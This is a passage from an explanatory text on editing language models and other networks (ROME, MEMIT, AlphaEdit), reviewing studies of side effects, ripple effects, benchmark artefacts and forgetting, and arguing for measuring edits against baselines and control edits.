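- **Success** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
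- The **paraphrase score** is the same share for reworded prompts.
- The **neighbour score** uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true. It is the share for which the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
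| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on both paraphrases of the edited fact and facts about similar subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not also change the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine, which happened with some other methods.

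Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from ROME with texts from the limited form of further training. They were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's text over the other as more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent, a difference that the automatic measures had not detected.

The success measure is lenient. If the new answer has a probability of 3% and the old one 2%, the edit counts as a success even though the model will probably output something else.

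### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

Causal tracing seems to identify where a model stores a fact, so we might expect edits to work best there. Meng and colleagues found support for this. On average, edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers, where tracing had shown large effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, already completed correctly, and edited each one at several layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

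Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and the last layer's poor score probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But the researchers found the same pattern with paraphrases and neighbours, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing was somewhat more informative in an artificial task that copied its own set-up, where the edit had to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

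The results show that an editor cannot determine which layer to change from knowing which layers carry a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add. Arad and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a word and producing it.

Despite the study's results, understanding may still be useful for editing. ROME's formula comes from an account of how a layer retrieves facts, and that account was good enough for nearly every edit to succeed on its own prompt. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues think research on models' internals will probably improve editing eventually. They tested only short factual prompts on two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

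### Facts that should change with the edit

When a footballer moves to a new team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They tested three methods that edit weights, including ROME, by asking questions about facts related to each edit. To make the test fair, they counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

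Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, so a new sibling for Prince was also a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson. Accuracy was lower on other consequences. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, it was 26.5% on logical consequences, such as whether the new sibling also had Prince as a sibling. It was about 38% both on questions that combined the edit with another fact, such as the profession of Prince's sibling, and on facts that should have stayed the same, such as his mother's name.

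The edits often disturbed related facts without updating them. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, a larger model. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of these cases, avoided answering in 45%, with words such as "unknown", and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

On LLaMA, a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact outperformed ROME by 29 percentage points. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but someone has to supply the fact each time. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) summarises evidence that edited models become less accurate as the number of reasoning steps from the edited fact increases.

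*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers an explanation. A fact's gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the model more or less likely to state that fact. If two facts have similar gradients, editing one is likely to affect the other, whether or not they are logically related. An edit can therefore fail to change a fact that follows from it and strengthen one that contradicts it.

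Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found many apparent cases of such a contradiction. They used nine recent methods to make edits such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. On one data set, MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once, made Llama 3 8B give the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts. But the model also gave the new answer to 69.4% of prompts ending in "is not", where that answer was wrong.

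Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits rely on a shortcut between a name and an answer, and that the whole approach may be unsound. Their claim that every method collapsed on all four data sets is overstated, because on one of them Llama 3 gave the new answer to at most 8.2% of the negated prompts. An unedited model may also continue "is not" with a familiar answer, so editing may not be responsible for all of these errors.

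Their other test, which avoids negation, presents the new fact as a statement and asks the model whether it is true. On the same data set as before, MEMIT's edits to Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 93.4% of ordinary prompts, but the model judged only 37.3% of the new statements correctly, which is worse than guessing.

### How standard tests reveal the answer

Ordinary test prompts can make an edit look more successful than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test from everyday questions and edited models to correct the answers they had got wrong. Six methods, each making one edit at a time to Llama 2 7B, corrected an average of 38.5% of these answers, compared with success rates of about 96% reported in the usual tests.

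One reason for the difference is teacher forcing. The usual test gives the model the correct earlier tokens when scoring each token of an answer. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, the test still supplies "Wilhelm" before checking the next token. In ordinary use, the first mistake could lead to others.

The usual test also cuts off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. This hid an error when an edited model gave the correct answer, "April 1st", but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with ROME and had a language model judge its answers. It judged 95.4% correct when the answers were cut to the correct length, and 47.8% when the edited model stopped on its own. Adding instructions to the prompt, as people often do, narrowed this gap to 78.3% against 55.6%.

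The methods also varied widely around the average of 38.5%. ROME corrected 58.5% of Llama 2's answers and MEMIT 55.2%, while two methods that store new facts outside the original weights corrected only 1.2% and 21.6%. Since the model had answered all these questions wrongly before, a single ROME edit still helped more often than not.

### Damage from repeated edits

The layer with two numbers shows why edits can interfere with each other. After the edit that sent (1, 0) to (0, 1), the key (0.8, 0.6) wrongly produced (0, 1.4). Suppose the editor makes a second edit to restore that key's old value, with *C* still the identity matrix. The new matrix has the rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.36, 0.52). It gives (0.8, 0.6) its old value again, but (1, 0) now produces (0.64, 0.36), so the repair has undone most of the original edit. The repair also changes the output for (0, 1) to (0.48, 0.52).

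*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases of forgetting in a language model that is edited repeatedly. At first, the model gradually loses earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it suddenly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then tested the models on the edited questions. ROME and MEMIT corrected at most 0.2% of the answers, and the models kept fewer than 3% of their original answers to unrelated questions. A form of further training did best, correcting an average of 40.5% of the answers. MEMIT did better when it made many edits together, but no method in the batch tests corrected as many as 30% of the answers after 1,000 edits.

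*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some single edits with ROME were enough to make each of three language models collapse, leaving them extremely poor at predicting ordinary text. The original ROME code computed its keys inconsistently, which may have caused part of the problem. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, but it still failed after 1,000 edits.

### Keeping edits away from other facts

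Newer methods try to prevent this damage by restricting the edit. One of the best known is AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025. It takes a sample of keys for facts worth keeping, *K*₀, and allows only changes Δ that have no effect on them:

Δ*K*₀ = 0

Suppose an editor of the small layer protects the key (0.8, 0.6) before sending (1, 0) to (0, 1). The new matrix has the rows (0, 4/3) and (1, −1/3). It makes the requested change and keeps the value for (0.8, 0.6) exactly the same. But the unprotected key (0, 1) now produces (4/3, −1/3), a larger disturbance than before. If the editor then protects the edited key too, no further edit is possible, because any change to the matrix would alter the value for at least one of the two protected keys.

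A real layer has far more dimensions, so it has room for many more edits. AlphaEdit also protects earlier edits less strictly than it does the original sample, using a penalty instead of an exact constraint.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original tests and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows success on *CounterFact*, where an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one.

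| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

AlphaEdit lasted much longer than ROME or MEMIT, and the models' general abilities declined gradually instead of collapsing. But we would expect a figure near 50% if the model no longer favoured either answer. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that around 5,000 edits use up the available directions. That would not explain GPT-J's recovery, and they can't say whether the recovery was real or an error in the test.

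Even at 2,000 edits, the neighbour score for Llama 3 8B had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%, although AlphaEdit should leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The rule covers only the sampled keys, so neighbouring facts can still change. The edited models also often wrote incoherent text, even though their success scores matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or the software caused the incoherence.

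With many more edits, Llama 3 8B lost abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, it also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that only sound unsafe.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, where success reached 99.8% and the neighbour score fell by only four points. On Gemma 2 2B, success reached only 45.3%. The researchers suspect this is because Gemma rescales the edited network's output before adding it to the hidden values, while AlphaEdit assumes the output is added unchanged. If they are right, an editor needs to understand how this part of the model works, even if knowing where a particular fact is stored would not help.

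Researchers have also adapted MEMIT to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports no observable drop in scores on six general benchmarks after editing. But all six require only single-token answers, so a model could give the right answer, continue with something false, and still score well.

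## Why edits should be tested before and after they are made

An editor can be wrong about what an edit did or about why a score changed. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, someone who checked only the edited facts would think nearly all the edits had worked and would miss the damage to neighbouring facts. HILL's users saw accuracy rise, but without a control edit nobody can tell whether their choices caused the gain.

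### The argument for testing

The argument has four premises:

1. An editor's expectation of what an edit will do rests on a label or a picture of the thing they are changing.
2. A label or picture covers only part of what that thing does in the model.
3. The expectation is therefore not evidence of the edit's effect.
4. A measured change can be credited to the edit only by comparison with a baseline, which is the model's performance without the edit, and with a control edit.

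If these claims are true, an editor who wants to know what an edit does has to measure the model before and after the edit.

The first premise holds for most, but not all, of the editors in the earlier cases. Someone who moves an unlabelled slider back and forth soon expects it to have the same effect again. *Measured Sliders* sets a slider's scale by measuring the slider's effects. These exceptions to the premise still support the conclusion, because the expectations are based on trials.

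There is good evidence for the second premise. Turning down Gemma's disclaimer feature also made the model refer to itself as "we", which nothing in the label suggested. Some labels do predict effects well, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed, but an editor can't tell which labels are reliable by reading them.

The third premise is too strong. Classifiers improved when people used the names of concepts to choose which ones to remove, but got slightly worse when concepts were removed at random, so the names must have given people some useful information. A label can be a good reason to try an edit, but it isn't enough to show that the edit worked, and the argument depends only on that weaker claim.

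The fourth premise combines two comparisons. Running the same inputs through the model with and without the edit is enough to show that the edit caused the difference, if nothing else changes. Comparing the edit with a control edit of the same kind and size shows whether the editor's particular choice mattered or any such change would have had the same effect. Someone who claims that their insight improved the model needs the control edit, but someone who only wants a better model does not.

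### Before the edit

Before making an edit, editors should test more than the behaviour they want to change, because they can detect a side effect only by comparing scores from before and after. The baseline also has to account for anything else that happens along with the edit. If the edit involves ten more rounds of training, the edited model should be compared with an unedited model that has also had ten more rounds.

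The editor should then write down which answers they expect to change, in which direction and by roughly how much, and what should stay the same. Deciding what should stay the same takes some thought, because a change elsewhere may be a proper consequence of the edit. For example, if the edit changes a footballer's club, the answer about which league they play in may need to change too.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, dealt with this problem in a simulation of two discs moving and colliding in a box. They changed their network's 192 hidden numbers once, so that it would continue as if one disc had a different velocity, and then let it predict the next 12 steps by itself. The new velocity should alter later positions and collisions, so they required only the quantities it could not affect to stay the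 same.

Liu and Chen also fixed their criteria for success before the decisive tests, and compared each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. Velocity edits confined to four directions in the hidden space passed, and also met a rule, set in advance, that the method had to work on at least two of three newly trained networks. Edits to a disc's position failed the comparisons that check whether an edit is specific to its target. If Liu and Chen had chosen their criteria afterwards, they could more easily have explained that failure away.

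The last step before making an edit is a quick trial, which can be a preview, like the filmstrips in *GANSlider*, or a test on a copy of the model. A copy matters most for lasting edits, because a second edit meant to repair damage from the first may not restore the model, as in the earlier example of the layer with two numbers.

### Telling understanding from luck

A written prediction also helps to show whether the editor understood the edit. Suppose two people each set *a* to 0 in the bird classifier. It stops classifying the feathered hat as a bird, but the feather duster's classification stays the same. One person had written that only the hat's classification would change, while the other had expected both to change. They made the same edit, but only the first person predicted its effects correctly.

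One correct prediction could be luck. Someone who guesses at random whether each of ten edits will raise or lower a score has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right, and a 5.5% chance of at least eight. Random guessing may also be too easy a standard. If eight of the ten edits lower the score, a person who always predicts a fall gets eight right without knowing anything about the individual edits. An editor's predictions should therefore be right more often than those of the best simple rule.

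Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) found in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that people's success at changing a model's output can differ from their ability to predict it. Their 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants first guessed the model's answer and then edited the text to make the model less confident in its answer. In practice rounds, some participants also saw which words the model associated with each answer.

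One of the models used BERT, an early language model from Google. Participants working with it were helped most by explanations from a simpler model that the researchers had trained to imitate it. They saw the 20 words that the simpler model associated most strongly with each answer, along with highlighted words in the review. In later rounds without this help, they reversed the BERT model's answer on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never seen an explanation. But they were no better at predicting its answers, guessing correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the other group.

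Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few links between words and answers without learning how all the words in a review combine. But their participants edited text, not representations, and predicted the model's answer to a whole review rather than the effect of their own changes. For someone who edits a representation, predicting the edit's effect is a more direct test.

It also helps to hide the score while people choose their edits, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did in their study of concept removal.

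### Fifteen more right answers in a thousand

Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph contains a bird. An editor finds a feature that responds to open water, judges it irrelevant and deletes it. She predicts that the classifier will make fewer mistakes on photographs of boats and beaches and will do as well as before on photographs of birds.

On 1,000 held-out photographs, accuracy rises from 85.0% to 86.5%. The deletion fixes 40 errors and makes 25 new ones, while the other 935 photographs stay right or wrong as before. McNemar's test uses only the photographs that changed. If the deletion made no real difference to accuracy, each change would be as likely to be a new error as a fix. The test measures how far the result is from an even split:

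(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 = 3.46

The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, which an edit with no real effect on accuracy would reach only about 5% of the time. The statistic here is below that threshold, so the gain of 1.5 points could plausibly be chance. If the deletion had fixed 15 errors and introduced none, accuracy would have risen by the same amount, but the statistic would have been 225 / 15 = 15, above the threshold.

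The edit may still be useful even though the result fell short of the threshold. If the edit really fixes and causes errors at these rates, the editor would need to test it on about 2,300 photographs to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

The average also hides a serious loss. Fifty of the photographs show diving birds with little more than a head or tail above the water.

| Photographs | Number | Errors fixed | Errors made | Change in accuracy |
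|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving birds | 50 | 1 | 11 | −20.0 points |
| All others | 950 | 39 | 14 | +2.6 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 25 | +1.5 points |

For these birds, water was useful evidence, so the editor's prediction about real birds was wrong. If the deletion made no difference to this group, a split at least as uneven as 1 to 11 would occur about 0.6% of the time. That is strong evidence of harm if she had decided beforehand to check diving birds, but weaker if she picked the worst of 20 groups after looking at them all, because a standard correction for 20 tests would require a probability below 0.25%. She should name the groups in advance or check a suspicious one on new photographs.

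Whether to keep the edit depends on where people will use the classifier. With these gains and losses, the edit lowers overall accuracy when diving birds make up more than about 12% of the photographs. It could help a classifier for holiday pictures and harm one attached to a camera by a lake.

To find out whether her choice of feature mattered, the editor can instead delete randomly chosen features of similar weight, one at a time, and test each version on the same photographs. If the choice made no difference, deleting the water feature would have only a one in 20 chance of outperforming every one of 19 random deletions.

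### Side effects outside the task

The 1,000 photographs test only the task that the editor wanted to improve. A language model has many other abilities, and an edit can damage them even when the model tests well on the target task.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report with contributions from 75 experts, describes editing techniques as imperfect and says they "typically introduce unintended side effects on model behaviour". It also notes that edits can need less computing or data than further training.

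That judgment covers research up to May 2024, before AlphaEdit and many of the other methods and tests in the earlier cases. The abstract of a later report in the series, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), does not mention editing, so it does not show whether the judgment has changed.

Measurements of particular methods are better evidence than either report's summary. They suggest that side effects are still common but vary greatly in size, and an editor can't predict that size from the method alone. AlphaEdit, for example, disturbed neighbouring facts far more in Llama 3 8B than in Qwen2.5 3B.

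### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers can also look for side effects inside the model. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring an edit's completeness, which is how fully it changes the property it targets, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties.

Their test used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. BERT has to choose "locks" or "lock" depending on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The edit is meant to make the representation encode the subject as plural without changing how it encodes the number of the other noun, "keys".

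To check this, the researchers trained separate "validation probes" to read each property from the hidden values. They trained these on different sentences from the ones used for the probes that guided the edits. They also chose the sentences so that the grammatical number of one noun gave no clue to the number of the other. Otherwise, a probe for the number of "boy" might have relied partly on "keys".

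The two scores are

completeness = 1 − *d*(after, goal)

selectivity = 1 − *d*(after, before) / *m*

where *d* is the distance between two sets of probabilities, and *m* is the largest distance possible from the original set. For a property with two values, *d* is simply the difference in the probability of one of them.

Suppose after the edit, the probe gives "boy" a 0.9 probability of being plural. The goal was 1, so completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that the probability that "keys" is plural has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, a distance of 0.3. The largest possible distance was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.625.

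Canby and colleagues combine the scores in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × 0.9 × 0.625 / (0.9 + 0.625) ≈ 0.74

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but if the probe already assigned a probability of 1 to the subject being singular, the edit's completeness and reliability are both 0.

The table shows three of the six methods they tested on BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable strength.

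| Method | What it does to the property | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches it, using a linear probe | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases it, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

With every method, edits strong enough to change the target fully also disturbed the other noun. Methods that used nonlinear probes were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three.

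AlterRep and INLP used the same probes in this study, but switching the property with AlterRep worked much better than erasing it with INLP. Canby and colleagues point out that BERT routinely represents plural subjects, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were not trained on such a state either, so INLP's low completeness may be partly a failure of the measurement.

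Selectivity matters for interpretation as well as for safety. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that if an edit disturbs many properties, a change in the model's behaviour might come from the edit to the target property or from damage to the others. An editor who sees only the model's final answer can't tell which of these caused the change.

Both scores are only as reliable as the probes. This experiment checked a single property besides the target, so an edit could score well and still damage something that nobody had trained a probe to read. It also covered only one older model and one point of grammar. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B and the small model Pythia-70M, again with tests of grammar. Completeness and selectivity also do not measure whether the change was a good idea, so the editor still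 has to test the model's answers.

### Effects that fade, grow or reverse

An edit's effect can also change after the editor stops editing. This is easiest to see in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will look after each action. A world model bases each prediction on its previous ones, so one edit can affect many later steps.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, edited three such models on the video games Crafter and CoinRun and on Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. They changed the hidden values during one prediction, then let the model continue for eight more steps. For comparison, they ran the unedited model with the same actions and the same random noise.

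The first edit was nearly ideal. It replaced the model's hidden values with those the model would have computed from the real image. Nobody could use this edit in practice, because it requires the information the model is trying to predict, but it shows how much a correction at that point in the network could achieve.

In one CoinRun example, the ideal edit raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was only 70.0%, but without the edit it would have fallen to 61.3%, so the edit was still helping. Comparing the later score only with the 72.2% measured before the edit would have wrongly suggested that the edit had made accuracy slightly worse.

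The next table shows the ideal edit's average gains for one of the models, DIAMOND, in points on each task's own scale.

| Task | During the edit | Average over the next eight steps | At the eighth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | +15.2 | +10.8 | +8.0 |
| Cartpole | +6.0 | +9.0 | +12.7 |
| CoinRun | +7.6 | +4.1 | +1.5 |

Across all nine combinations of model and task, the ideal edit improved later predictions on average, but the benefit shrank over time in five of them. It shrank in both games but doubled on Cartpole. By the eighth step on CoinRun, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

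More realistic edits, which did not use the real image, had smaller and less consistent effects. Some averages changed sign: for example, one method improved DIAMOND's CoinRun predictions by 0.4 points during the edit, then worsened them by an average of 0.2 points over the next eight steps. The later figure is also compatible with no effect, so the benefit may have disappeared rather than reversed.

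Yao and colleagues used control edits to find out why some edits failed. They shrank the ideal edit to the size of the realistic one. If the shrunken edit still helped, the realistic edit must have pointed in the wrong direction. If it helped little but the full-sized one helped a lot, the realistic edit had mainly been too small. They found examples of both problems.

Researchers trained one kind of edit to improve the next four predictions instead of the current one. On Cartpole, this raised the edit's average benefit for DIAMOND over eight steps from 0.3 to 3.2 points. On CoinRun, it turned a small benefit into a loss of 1.2 points. Training for later effects helped in five of the nine combinations, so edits trained this way still need to be tested for those effects.

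Undoing an edit can also be harder than it looks. In DreamerV3, an edit to a value that the model sampled at each step soon affected the model's long-term memory. Restoring the sampled value at the next step left most of the later effect in place, but restoring the memory removed that effect.

The audit did not include language models, but they also build on their own output, since each new word depends on the words before it. Someone who tests a steering edit on the first sentence of an answer should also read the rest.

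### Objections to testing

People can make useful edits without fully understanding a representation, as Tucker and colleagues did when they improved simulated driving. An edit that passes thorough tests may be perfectly usable, which is a reason to rely more on tests. Understanding still helps people decide what to test. An editor who knew how the classifier used water would have thought to test it on diving birds, while someone who looked only at the overall score would have had no reason to.

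Tests cannot cover every situation, because general-purpose systems accept too many possible inputs for anyone to search them all. The interim report of 2024 makes a similar point about attacks. Testing a random sample can still put an upper limit on how often an edit is likely to cause errors. If an edit causes no new errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that it causes them in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. With 50 cases, the limit is about 6%. These limits don't apply to different kinds of input, or when someone deliberately searches for failures, so the editor should keep monitoring a lasting edit in use and keep the old weights.

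**Repeated testing on the same data overfits the edit.** Someone who tries 20 useless edits on those data, each with an independent 5% chance of looking significant, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. Geissler and colleagues suggest using validation scores to check human intuition, but a score used to guide the edits can't also be the final test.

In their audit of world models, Yao and colleagues tuned ten kinds of realistic edit on one set of data and tested them on another, across nine combinations of model and task. In 68 of the 90 cases, the edit did worse on the new data, and in 25 it went from helping to harming. Many of these effects were close to zero, so some of the reversals were probably due to chance, but other effects were large. One edit improved DIAMOND's later Cartpole predictions by 3.8 points on the tuning data, which came from only six episodes,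 and worsened them by 2.9 points on new episodes. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect there.

The fix is to choose the edit using one set of data, then test the final choice once on another. Testing on new data revealed the harm in those 25 cases, so the objection applies to reusing data, not to testing.

**Testing can take more effort than a small edit is worth.** This is true of many edits to a single case. A person who moves a slider will look at the picture anyway, and that is enough of a test. Finding out what people understand is also expensive. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on their study, which took 90 minutes of each participant's time. But checking whether an edit worked can take much less time and money, because a program can run stored examples through the model before and after the edit. The harm from a mistake in a lasting edit also keeps growing. If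 a classifier handles 100,000 photographs a month, an edit that lowers its accuracy by one percentage point adds 1,000 errors every month until someone notices.
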